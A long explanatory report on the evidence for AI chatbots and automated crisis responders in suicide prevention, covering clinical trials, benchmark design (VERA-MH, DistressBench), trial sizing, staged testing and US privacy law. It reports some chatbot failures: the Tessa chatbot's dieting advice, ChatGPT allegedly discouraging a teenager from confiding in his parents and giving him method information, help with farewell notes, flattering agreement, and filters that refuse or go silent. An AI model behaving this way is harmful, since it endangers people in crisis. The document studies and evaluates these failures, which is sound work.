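*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) describes another randomised test of a short intervention by Koko and university researchers, this time within social media. Neville cites the paper in connection with the controversy over Koko's AI-drafted messages, but those messages were part of a separate experiment.

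### Therapy chatbots

Therapy chatbots have better trial evidence than crisis responders, but for a different task. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, Dartmouth College, 2025) enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them could use a chatbot called Therabot, while the other 104 waited for access.

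Among people with depression, average scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting group. Anxiety symptoms and concerns about eating also improved more with Therabot. The benefit for depression is large enough to matter, although people on a waiting list know they aren't getting treatment, which can exaggerate the difference.

The trial excluded people who were actively suicidal. Staff monitored the conversations, contacting participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and intervening 13 times to correct the chatbot's inappropriate replies, including medical advice. The results therefore apply to a supervised chatbot for people outside an acute crisis. Without that supervision, the outcomes might have been worse.

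Jacobson, who led the Therabot project, told MIT Technology Review that an early version trained on internet forums replied like a depressed person instead of a therapist. A version trained on therapy transcripts picked up clichés and filler. The team eventually wrote its own conversations to show the model how to respond. Helpline transcripts may be more useful than forums or therapy transcripts, but Therabot succeeded without them.

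Other trials made different comparisons. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared a scripted version of the chatbot Woebot with a generative AI version among 160 adults for two weeks. The trial could show whether generative AI caused obvious new problems, but not whether either version was better than no chatbot. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Including ChatGPT is sensible because many people who might use a specialised chatbot already have access to a general one.

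None of these trials is large enough to rule out rare harm. If nobody in a group of n people experiences a harmful event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a group the size of Therabot's, that is 2.8%. A chatbot could therefore be dangerous when a million people use it, even if nobody in such a trial attempted suicide.

### Tests with suicidal people

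A few studies have included people who were suicidal. In a pilot trial published in 2021, Dimeff and colleagues studied 31 acutely suicidal adults in hospital emergency departments. Some received usual care, while others also used Jaspr Health, a tablet app in which a scripted virtual guide helped them describe their situation and make a safety plan. People who used the app reported less distress and agitation. But the trial was small, and hospital staff were nearby throughout.

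A newer study, *feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning*, randomised 51 adolescents with recent suicidal thoughts to three short interventions, including a chat-based session for planning what to do in a crisis. It doesn't describe the chat as automated, so it isn't evidence that automated responders help. *Suicide prevention using self guided digital interventions* refers to growing evidence that digital programmes people work through alone reduce suicidal thoughts. These programmes are often more like an online course than a conversation with someone at immediate risk of suicide.

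The most detailed recent field results show how hard it is to involve a human. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, studied Sona, a generative chatbot for mental wellbeing, with adults from online research panels. When someone reported suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire, the app showed crisis numbers and alerted a clinician, who tried to phone the person.

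In the first phase, 81 of 624 people (13%) reported such thoughts, and clinicians reached 25 of them. The second phase included only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. It added text messages and software to scan conversations for suicidal thoughts. Over 30 days, 172 of 650 people triggered at least one alert, and clinicians reached 73 of them (42%).

Staff started trying to contact people about 11 minutes after an alert, on average. But the software checked each conversation only after it had ended, so if someone described a plan early in a long chat, the clinician would learn about it much later. Sona was instructed to respond to such disclosures during the chat.

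The study had no control group and didn't test whether the alerts made anyone safer. Seven people who had triggered alerts were invited to interviews, and those who took part had generally found the contact acceptable and helpful, though people who ignored the calls might disagree. Any helpline that promises human backup should publish how often a human reaches the person.

### Tessa, and what happens after a successful trial

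Good trial results can stop applying when a company changes its chatbot. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, on its website. Psychologists had written Tessa's replies in advance.

Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had tested this scripted approach in a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used the chatbot and half joined a waiting list. At three and six months, the chatbot group had slightly less concern about weight and body shape, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. They were also less likely to have developed an eating disorder. The benefit was modest, and the trial tested Tessa as a prevention programme, not as a replacement for a helpline.

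In March 2023, NEDA told its helpline staff, who had recently voted to form a union, that it would close the helpline. It planned to keep offering its chatbot, Tessa, but denied that the chatbot was a replacement. In late May, the activist Sharon Maxwell posted that Tessa had advised her to count calories, eat less than she burned and weigh herself regularly, even though she had told it about her eating disorder. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA withdrew Tessa the next day.

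Cass, the company that ran the software, said it had added a generative AI feature in 2022. NEDA said it hadn't been told about this change and wouldn't have approved it. If Cass's account is right, the version on the website was no longer the one researchers had tested in the trial, and the psychologists' script doesn't explain the harmful advice.

The same thing could happen to a crisis responder if its developer replaces the underlying model or loosens its instructions. A helpline would need the right to refuse such changes and a way to decide which ones require a new trial.

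### Deaths and rescues involving general chatbots

Many more people confide in general chatbots than in the small, specialised systems that researchers test. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT, which had played a therapist called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist hadn't known how badly she was suffering.

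ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Laura Reiley's daughter, but it's unclear whether she contacted it. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. This is plausible, because someone who can tell a chatbot everything may feel less need to tell a friend. But she might have told nobody even without the chatbot, and we can't tell from the conversations alone.

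Other families have sued. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. NPR reports that most companies have tightened their safeguards over the past year, so these conversations may not show how current models would respond.

Some users also report that chatbots saved their lives. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These accounts deserve to be taken as seriously as the families'. But the survey couldn't include anyone who had died, and people who disliked Replika had probably stopped using it.

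Neither the deaths nor the rescues give a rate. To calculate a death rate, researchers would need to know how many suicidal people had used a chatbot and how many of them had died. To find out whether the chatbot made a difference, they would also need the death rate among similar people who hadn't used one.

OpenAI said in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. The same person can be counted in many weeks, and the figure doesn't show what happened to anyone afterwards.

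Individual cases are hard to interpret, as a rough calculation shows. About 720,000 people die by suicide each year in a world of roughly 8.2 billion. At that rate, ChatGPT's 900 million users would account for about 79,000 suicides a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of those people would inevitably have discussed suicide with it. But if the chatbot increased that total by just 1%, about 790 more people would die each year, and nobody would notice the increase in worldwide statistics.

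A case-control study could help by comparing the chatbot histories of people who died with those of living users of similar age, background and level of risk. Researchers would need families' permission and the companies' cooperation. Detailed cases are still useful for showing how a chatbot can fail, such as by mentioning a helpline and then continuing for months as somebody's only confidant.

### Is a machine better than nobody?

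Supporters of automated responders can reasonably argue that the alternative is often no conversation at all. Contacts to 988 rose by 15% in the year to March 2026 and by nearly 50% over two years, according to KFF. Funding was too low to meet demand in nearly half of US states, according to estimates cited in the youth suicide study. Fewer than one in five people in crisis contact the line, according to *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026).

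More counsellors would shorten the waits but wouldn't reach everyone. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that some people avoid helplines because they fear the police or an involuntary stay in hospital. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, young adults valued the privacy of texting and the chance to edit what they wrote, but disliked that many conversations were nonspecific. A chatbot might appeal to people who can't face talking to a person.

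Saltz and Leibowicz also argue that ending a conversation when someone mentions suicide could itself be harmful, because the person may feel abandoned. A general chatbot therefore can't avoid the problem by refusing to talk, and a short, kind reply that helps the person reach a human is probably better than silence.

But the claim that an automated responder is better than nobody needs evidence, because the forum's users sometimes felt worse. The comparison also applies only to people who would otherwise have had nobody to talk to. Others would have waited ten minutes for a counsellor or phoned a friend.

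Suppose that a human conversation prevents h suicide attempts per 1,000 people, and an automated one prevents m. Of the people who use the automated responder, a share s would otherwise have reached a human. Compared with not offering the responder, the number of attempts it prevents per 1,000 users is

(1 − s)m − s(h − m) = m − sh

An automated responder does good overall only if s, the share of its users who would otherwise have talked to a human, is smaller than m/h, where m and h are the rates at which the responder and humans prevent suicide attempts. For example, if humans prevent six attempts per 1,000 people and the responder prevents two, it does good overall only if less than a third of its users would otherwise have talked to a human. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured m or s. If the responder causes more attempts than it prevents, m is negative and it does harm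 whatever the value of s.

The way a helpline introduces the responder therefore affects s. If it offers the responder only to people who are already waiting and keeps their place in the queue, few of them will lose a human conversation. If it puts the responder first and makes the counsellor hard to find, s could be high. A helpline might also use the responder as a reason to hire fewer counsellors, which would raise s further.

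An automated responder that is slightly better than nothing could still be a poor choice if the same budget would pay for enough counsellors to answer most of the people waiting. But software may cost very little per conversation once a helpline has built and tested it, while a counsellor can handle only a few people at a time. A fair assessment would compare what each option achieves for the same total cost, including supervision and emergency backup.

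### How large would a trial have to be?

Showing that a responder prevents suicide attempts would take a very large trial, because attempts are uncommon even among people at risk. Suppose that 2% of people attempt suicide in the months after contacting a helpline, and that a good responder would reduce this to 1.5%. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

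Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.015. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there isn't one, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation is 7.84 × 0.034375 / 0.000025, or about 10,800 people per group. The researchers would expect around 216 attempts in one group and 162 in the other.

If only 41% of people responded to follow-up, as in the Koko study, the researchers would have to enrol about 26,000 people per group to make up for the missing answers. Even then, the result could be wrong if people who had attempted suicide were less likely to respond in one group than in the other.

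Deaths are even rarer, so a trial would need about 220,000 people per group to detect a fall from 0.1% to 0.075%. The 0.1% starting rate is close to the suicide rate among the older male helpline users in Hong Kong, so it isn't unrealistically low.

A different trial could test whether the responder is nearly as safe as a human. If the true rate of suicide attempts were 2% in both groups, researchers would need about 12,300 people per group to rule out an increase of half a percentage point or more. A smaller trial could easily miss a serious increase, so a result of "no significant difference" wouldn't show that the responder was as safe.

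These trials would be large but possible. Two groups of 10,800 people would together be about 3% of those who texted Crisis Text Line in 2025. Getting consent, following up reliably and keeping participants safe would be harder than finding enough people. The ethical objection to withholding help would be weaker if everyone kept their place in the queue for a human and a randomly chosen group could talk to the automated responder while they waited.

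That design would show only whether the responder is better than the usual wait, not whether it could replace the counsellor.

### What can researchers measure sooner?

A helpline cannot run a trial of 20,000 people every time it changes a prompt, so it needs intermediate outcomes that occur sooner or more often than suicide attempts and are plausibly linked to safety.

| Outcome | Why it is useful | How it could mislead |
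|---|---|---|
| The person reaches a counsellor or attends treatment | Service records can confirm it | The service may be slow or unhelpful |
| Intent to die at the end of the conversation | It is linked to later suicidal thoughts and behaviour | People may deny it to end the questions |
| Suicidal thoughts after a day, a week and a month | It shows whether an improvement lasts | People who are doing badly may not answer |
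| The person moves away from the means of suicide | It makes an attempt harder | It is difficult to check |
| Serious failures, such as harmful advice or a missed disclosure | Reviewers can find them before anyone attempts suicide | Rare failures appear only in large samples |
| Satisfaction or time spent chatting | It shows whether people will use the service | People may like reassurance that leaves them in danger |

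Intent to die is one of the best-supported early measures of whether a responder helps. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* found that it was the strongest predictor of whether suicidal callers would have suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts in the following weeks. But a responder could learn to get a reassuring answer without changing how the person feels, so someone independent should ask about intent again later.

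Callers' satisfaction is weak evidence that a crisis service helps people, because it can miss differences in continuing risk. Gould and colleagues found that callers who had been closer to acting on their suicidal thoughts were about as likely as others to say that the call had helped a lot. Yet 52% of those who had been extremely likely to act had suicidal thoughts again, compared with 28% of those who had been least likely to.

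Whether a person gets care is a more useful measure than whether they were referred. In the same interviews, receiving a referral to mental health care had no clear link with any of the outcomes. An earlier Lifeline study found that only 42% of callers had followed through on a referral about two weeks later. Researchers can sometimes check this in medical records instead of relying on people's memory. A study of the US veterans' crisis line matched 13,444 callers to their records and found that most had attended an appointment soon after their referral.

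In a trial of a responder that talks to people while they wait for a counsellor, the main early outcomes could be whether they speak to a counsellor that night and whether they still have suicidal thoughts a month later. The first matters because the responder might soothe people into leaving the queue. The researchers should record the outcome for anyone who leaves as unknown, not as a success, and try to find out what happened to them. An independent safety board should be able to stop the trial if the group using the responder has more suicide attempts, more emergency calls or more people who can't be reached.

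## What should a model be tested on before it talks to people in crisis?

A model should pass separate tests of whether it notices risk, asks about it, replies without causing harm, gets a human involved and stays safe over a long conversation. A good overall score can hide a failure on any one of them. Published tests cover only some of these abilities, mostly with invented users. They can rule out a model that is too dangerous to try on real people, but passing them doesn't show that a model is safe enough to answer people alone.

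### Five ways to fail Leah

| What the model must do | How to test it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice risk | Mix direct statements, hints and harmless messages, then count misses and false alarms | Leah writes that her sister can have her diving medals now, and the model praises her generosity |
| Ask about it | Send ambiguous messages and check for a clear question about suicide | Leah writes that she's "done", and the model suggests an early night |
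| Respond without harm | Have clinicians review replies, including replies to indirect requests | Leah wants help with a goodbye letter, and the model improves the wording |
| Escalate | Measure how often and how quickly a person answers, including when lines are busy | The model writes that help is coming, but the alert has failed |
| Stay safe over time | Run long conversations and return to them on later days | On the third night, the model agrees that nobody else understands her |

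A model can do well on one row and badly on the next. Testing only the first message would miss the last failure.

### How the main benchmarks work

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, from the mental health company Spring Health. Anyone can run it for free. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe a version in which a language model plays 100 users whose profiles vary in age, isolation, suicide risk and willingness to talk about that risk. Clinicians checked the profiles. Each simulated user has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns each.

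A second language model, the judge, then works through a flow chart of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. It rates the chatbot on detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the person to human care, being supportive and respecting the limits of AI. The possible ratings for each are best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, high potential for harm, and not relevant. The judge checks for the worst behaviours first and stops at the first one it finds, so a developer can see what caused a bad rating.

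DistressBench, from the AI data company Scale AI, uses fixed messages. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations. There are 299 conversations with a single user message, and nearly all the others have three. Each comes with a list of about ten things a good reply should do, drafted by a language model and heavily revised by the clinicians. Three judge models vote on whether the chatbot's last reply does each one. The score is

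S = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the importance a clinician gave to item i, from 1 to 20, and ℓᵢ is 1 if most of the judges think the reply satisfies it and 0 if not. Suppose that Leah's conversation has three items: naming a crisis line (12), asking whether she is safe (10) and sounding warm (4). A warm reply that asks about safety but names no crisis line scores 14/26, or 54%.

Of the 25 models tested, the best scored 88.4% and the median was 71.4%. The clinicians' own example replies scored 98.7%, but they wrote those with the list in front of them. These scores include partial credit, which makes the models look more reliable than they are. The best model did everything on the list in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model in only 2.3%.

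### What models get right and wrong

Most models notice obvious danger but have more trouble with hints. On DistressBench, the median model satisfied 82.5% of the items about recognising distress, although the weakest satisfied 20.2%. The company mpathic tested models in 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians, and Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

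Asking users about risk seems to be a bigger weakness, though the best evidence concerns older models. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In half of them, the judge found a high potential for harm because the chatbot hadn't established whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. DistressBench has no separate category for asking about risk, so a model could score well on it without being good at asking.

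Models are better at avoiding harmful statements than at helping. The median DistressBench model satisfied 94.5% of the items about harmless replies but only 46% of those about calming the situation. Rare harmful replies still matter, and two of Bentley and colleagues' 90 conversations included information about possible suicide methods. Newer models seem less likely to encourage suicide outright. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found a large improvement there. But most models were still too willing to help with farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent.

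Tests should also count silence as a failure. One model in DistressBench returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations with an escalating pattern but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that rewards refusal would have counted every empty reply as a success. A model can also withdraw gradually. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd et al., 2025) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk.

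In the best-known DistressBench result, models missed at least one recommended step towards help in 35.3% of the conversations in which they fully recognised the crisis. The research that Nix reported in October appears to be this study. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that the model named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% of them and offered no route to human help at any point in only 5.5%. If that sample is typical, models offered no route in about 2% of the conversations in which they had fully recognised a crisis (0.353 × 0.055). *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) wrongly describes the 35.3% as the share of conversations in which models recognised that a user was suicidal but didn't direct them to a hotline. Offering no route to help is still a serious failure, but it is much rarer than that headline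 suggests.

Long conversations are the least well tested. DistressBench scores were lower with several user messages (68.5%) than with one (74.2%), but the longer cases may have been harder. Separately, testers tried to provoke violations from one small Google model in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and 18 contained at least one. The most common was flattering agreement, followed by emotional dependency and reinforcement of psychosis. These results don't give a failure rate for ordinary users. However, Saltz and Leibowicz report that OpenAI has found its safeguards weaken over long conversations.

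The benchmarks also use different standards for a good reply. DistressBench's top model wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 for the typical model, and fell from first place to seventh after adjusting for length. Longer replies can meet more of the scoring criteria. But chatbots lose marks on VERA-MH for presenting help in an overwhelming way, and few people in Leah's state would read 747 words. Developers should therefore test on both benchmarks and ask people who have been suicidal to read some of the replies.

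### Can a model mark the test?

Clinicians can't read tens of thousands of conversations, so both benchmarks depend on automated judges. To check VERA-MH's judge, Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of the 90 conversations independently. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the main judge model and the clinicians' majority view.

Agreement was good on average but weaker on the most important cases. The four judge models caught between 77% and 85% of the clinicians' "high potential for harm" ratings, so a judge that reports no serious failures could have missed some. When clinicians disagreed with each other, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which suggests that parts of the standard are still unsettled. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, so outside clinicians should repeat the exercise.

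DistressBench's automated judges agreed well with clinicians, but only about a model's last reply. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label every turn, the clinicians' agreement with each other was close to chance, and the researchers abandoned that analysis. Until clinicians can agree on where a conversation started to go wrong, an automated judge can't reliably learn to find that point.

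A helpline using these tools should have clinicians read every conversation that the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. Without the random sample, the helpline would have no way to find out what the judge misses.

### Most alarms may be false

Suppose that 1% of people who use a general chatbot are at risk, and that a classifier correctly identifies 90% of those at risk (its sensitivity) and 90% of those who aren't (its specificity). In 10,000 conversations, the results would be:

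| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not at risk | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flags, or 8.3%, would be correct. A company that called the police after every flag would send them to eleven people who weren't at risk for each person who was. Showing all 1,080 people a crisis number would be much easier to justify.

The same classifier would be far more useful on a helpline. Suicide was tagged in 26% of rural Crisis Text Line conversations. If the same share of a helpline's texters were at risk, about 76% of the classifier's flags would be correct. But it would miss 260 at-risk people in every 10,000 conversations, compared with 10 for the general chatbot. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the developer also says who will use the model.

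This is also why a model should ask about suicide before it does anything drastic. Suppose it asks everyone flagged in the first example a direct question, and interprets the answers with the same 90% sensitivity and specificity. It would keep 81 of the 90 correct flags and only 99 of the 990 false ones, so 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. It would also miss nine more people at risk, so it should still offer help to people who say they are fine. In practice, somebody who hides their risk in one message may well hide it in the next, which would make the second check less effective than in this example.

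A model that avoids every harmful reply can still be unsafe if it refuses to help. In a 2025 RAND comparison that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, ChatGPT declined to answer a question about the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. Testing only for harmful replies would miss such refusals.

A model can correctly flag people as high risk without predicting which of them will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as estimating that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. A test should therefore check whether the model recognises danger and responds well, without claiming to measure whether it can predict a death.

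### How many clean tests are enough?

The 3/n limit on undetected harm, which applied to the therapy chatbot trials, also applies to tests. If a model's true rate of harmful replies is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. A model with no harmful replies in 200 tests could still reply harmfully in up to 1.5% of conversations. A developer would need 30,000 tests without a harmful reply to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000.

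Even that rate would allow a harmful reply in up to 150 of Crisis Text Line's 1.5 million conversations a year. The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches 77%, the developer needs about 39,000 clean tests. One harmful reply among the 30,000 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000.

The cost of testing is manageable. Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that testing one chatbot on VERA-MH costs about $220, or $1.10 for each of the 200 conversations. At that price, 30,000 conversations would cost about $33,000. Making the tests independent is harder. Running 100 simulated users 300 times each produces 30,000 conversations, but if none of them is a 75-year-old widower who jokes about dying, the model could fail with every such person and still get a perfect score.

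Developers also learn little about false alarms from VERA-MH. Only 10 of its 100 simulated users have no suicide risk, so a standard run includes just 20 conversations with them. A chatbot that raised no false alarms in those 20 could still have a false alarm rate of nearly 14%. Developers of a general chatbot should also test it on thousands of ordinary conversations, including ones with song lyrics, news stories and exaggerated complaints about homework.

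### Testing the product as well as the model

AI companies handle crises differently. Saltz and Leibowicz reviewed their public policies as of February 2026. Anthropic used a classifier that triggered a banner with crisis resources. OpenAI had ChatGPT respond with empathy, offer grounding exercises (techniques for focusing on one's surroundings) and point people to crisis lines. Google's policy was to redirect users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had published no policy on crises. The researchers knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to a human or reported them to the police.

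Participants in a March 2026 workshop run by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, wanted shared benchmarks because each company was testing its own system against its own standard. Leibowicz and Saltz (2026) argue in *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* that companies' internal checks can't replace independent ones. Spring Health similarly says in *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) that the field has no common definition of "safe enough".

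The workshop also identified a largely unsolved problem, the "warm handoff", which means putting the person directly in touch with someone who can help instead of just giving them a number. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* adds that some users prefer talking to AI and don't want to be passed on. According to Voss, Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line has said it is unclear who follows through on a chatbot's referral and whether the handoff works.

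VERA-MH evaluates only the chatbot's text, not banners, pop-ups or alerts to humans. A product could therefore be safer than its VERA-MH ratings suggest, or it could write a good reply but fail to deliver the alert.

ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature, which is meant to alert somebody the user has chosen, shows why testing should cover the whole process, from the conversation to the contact's response. Testers could set up accounts with adult volunteers as the contacts, act out a range of crises and record how many alerts arrive, how long they take and whether the volunteers know what to do. They should also include harmless conversations, since a false alert could expose something private. Technical tests wouldn't reveal some of the feature's limits. It can't help somebody who hasn't named a contact, and Sophie Rottenberg, whose case NPR reported, might not have wanted to name one. It could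 also put a teenager in danger if the contact is the person hurting her.

### Should real transcripts become test questions?

Real transcripts would make the tests more realistic. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at an average of 2.9 out of 5, and some complained informally that the simulated users repeated themselves. The simulated users were also poor at hiding suicidal thoughts when instructed to, which is a serious weakness in a test of whether a model notices hints. Their openness about these thoughts matched the researchers' instructions in only 36.5% of ratings.

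But a transcript stops being realistic as soon as the model writes something the counsellor didn't. Leah's second message answered the volunteer's question, so if the model asks something else, her recorded reply may make no sense. Real transcripts are therefore much better for testing whether a model notices risk or can write a single reply than for testing how it handles a whole conversation. The risk labels also need checking, because volunteers' ratings are often disputed.

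Testing a model on real transcripts also raises a consent problem, because most leading models run on their developers' computers and a helpline would normally have to send texters' words to those companies. Publishing the transcripts would be worse, because anyone could read them and developers might train on them, deliberately or by accident. A model that had trained on them could then score well from memory. Rein and colleagues guard against this by keeping half of DistressBench private. If a model does much better on the public half, it has probably trained on it.

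Ideally, a helpline would keep its transcripts, run the tests itself and release only the scores. It can do this with models it can download. For other models, clinicians could write new scenarios that reflect what they have learned from real conversations without copying anyone's story. DistressBench's writers followed a similar rule, and the benchmark contains no real transcripts. Workshop participants suggested that a trusted third party could hold sensitive conversations for researchers. It would need texters' consent and strong security because the conversations are so private.

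Crisis Text Line could contribute to the Youth AI Safety Institute's standards by turning what it knows about how teenagers describe their problems into invented cases and scoring rules. Tests for young people need this help. DistressBench scores were almost identical for users under and over 18, but Rein and colleagues warn that their criteria didn't cover the particular resources a child needs. Leah, for example, might need to know whether her parents will find out. Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, rated chatbots an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers' mental health support in November 2025, partly because they missed warning signs that emerged gradually.

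To be useful, a youth standard should state a maximum rate for each serious failure, the number of tests required and who must run them. It should also require results for long conversations. If the standard had no pass mark, a company could say it had "used the standard" whatever its score.

### From offline tests to release

A developer shouldn't move straight from a good benchmark score to real users. The stages below increase the risk gradually, and the developer should set and publish the limits before testing begins.

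| Stage | What happens | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | The model answers fixed scenarios, some of them kept secret from the developer | It encourages suicide, gives information about methods or ignores a direct statement of intent |
| Simulated users | It has tens of thousands of conversations, many of them long | The plausible rate of serious failures is above the limit, or failures increase as conversations get longer |
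| Supervised use | A counsellor reads every draft before the help-seeker sees it | Dangerous drafts are more common than the simulations predicted, or counsellors approve them |
| Controlled trial | Consenting people use the model while keeping their place in the queue for a human | An independent safety board finds more suicide attempts, emergencies or lost contacts than in the comparison group |
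| Monitored release | A small share of users get access, and clinicians review random conversations | Serious failures exceed the limit, or people the model escalates can't reach a human in time |

The third stage tests the counsellors as well as the model. A counsellor who has approved 200 good drafts may stop reading carefully, so the helpline should plant bad drafts in practice conversations and count how many get through. If counsellors miss many of them, supervision is less protective than it appears. Even if the model produces few dangerous drafts at this stage, that isn't enough reason to remove the counsellors, because a few thousand supervised conversations can't rule out a rare failure.

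After a failure, the developer can correct the model and repeat the stage with new scenarios, because repeating it with the old ones would show only that the model can now handle those. If the model fails with real users, the helpline should switch them to human counsellors immediately, so it needs enough staff on duty to take over.

Updates make earlier results less reliable, as Tessa's harmful diet advice showed. After any change to the model, its instructions or its safety filter, the product should repeat the first two stages. A new underlying model should also repeat supervised use, and should have a new trial if it behaves differently enough that the old results no longer apply. The helpline should test the exact version its users will get, because Rein and colleagues found that filtering by the company serving a model can materially change how two versions of it compare.

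Small declines are hard to detect. If an update doubled the rate of serious failures from 1 to 2 per 1,000 conversations, testers would need about 23,500 conversations with each version to detect the change, by the same formula that gave the size of a clinical trial. They should use the same judge and simulated users for both versions, since a change in either could look like a change in the chatbot. If the judge's supplier withdraws it, testers can have the new judge rescore the old conversations before comparing the results.

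## Which laws apply, and what should governance add?

In the United States, a free helpline can often license de-identified transcripts to a company without breaking any privacy law. European and British law is stricter, because a transcript may still count as personal data after names are removed. Newer chatbot laws mostly target AI therapists and companions, so a helpline's own automated responder could fall outside them. That leaves a lot to contracts and the helpline's own rules.

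### Health privacy and research rules in the United States

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, the companies that process their claims, and care providers that carry out certain transactions electronically, such as billing insurers. It also applies to contractors that handle patient data for any of these. HIPAA usually doesn't cover a volunteer text line that bills nobody, but it may cover a hospital's crisis line. Crisis Text Line would probably have come under HIPAA if its board had chosen to bill insurers electronically.

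Even that might not have stopped the Loris licence, because HIPAA doesn't restrict de-identified data. A provider can de-identify records by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small, or by removing 18 kinds of identifier, as long as it doesn't know that the remaining details could identify the person. Most of the 18 are details such as names, dates and account numbers. The last is a catch-all for unique characteristics, and official guidance gives the example of a patient described as the current president of a state university. Leah's diving injury and her move in the middle of the school year might count too, but software that searches for names and numbers would leave both in.

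Research rules have a similar gap. The federal Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person whom researchers interact with, or whose identifiable private information they use. By that definition, a properly de-identified archive contains no human subjects, so ethics boards often exempt studies that use one. The rule also applies mainly to research with federal funding, so a company that trains a product with its own money usually doesn't need ethics board review.

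### Children, charities and the consumer regulator

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires commercial online services to get a parent's permission before collecting personal data from children under 13. Crisis Text Line says it is exempt because it is a tax-exempt charity. It probably is exempt, though tax status alone doesn't decide this. The act exempts non-profits only if they are outside the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue a nominal non-profit that works for the profit of its members.

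The exemption matters more now that companies want data for AI. When the FTC amended its children's privacy rule in 2025, it explained that a company needs separate parental consent before disclosing a child's personal data to others for AI training, a requirement that doesn't apply to an exempt helpline.

The FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices also doesn't usually cover genuine charities. In 2004 the FTC accused the company Gateway Learning of acting unfairly by applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. A company that promised "Never ever ever" to sell data and then licensed the old conversations could have faced the same charge. State attorneys general can sometimes act against a charity, since they supervise charities and enforce their own consumer laws.

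A charity's business partners don't share its exemption. In 2023 the FTC required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' mental health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. Loris was also a for-profit company, so the FTC could have examined how it obtained and used the transcripts. To win a case, the agency would have had to show that Loris itself acted unfairly or deceptively.

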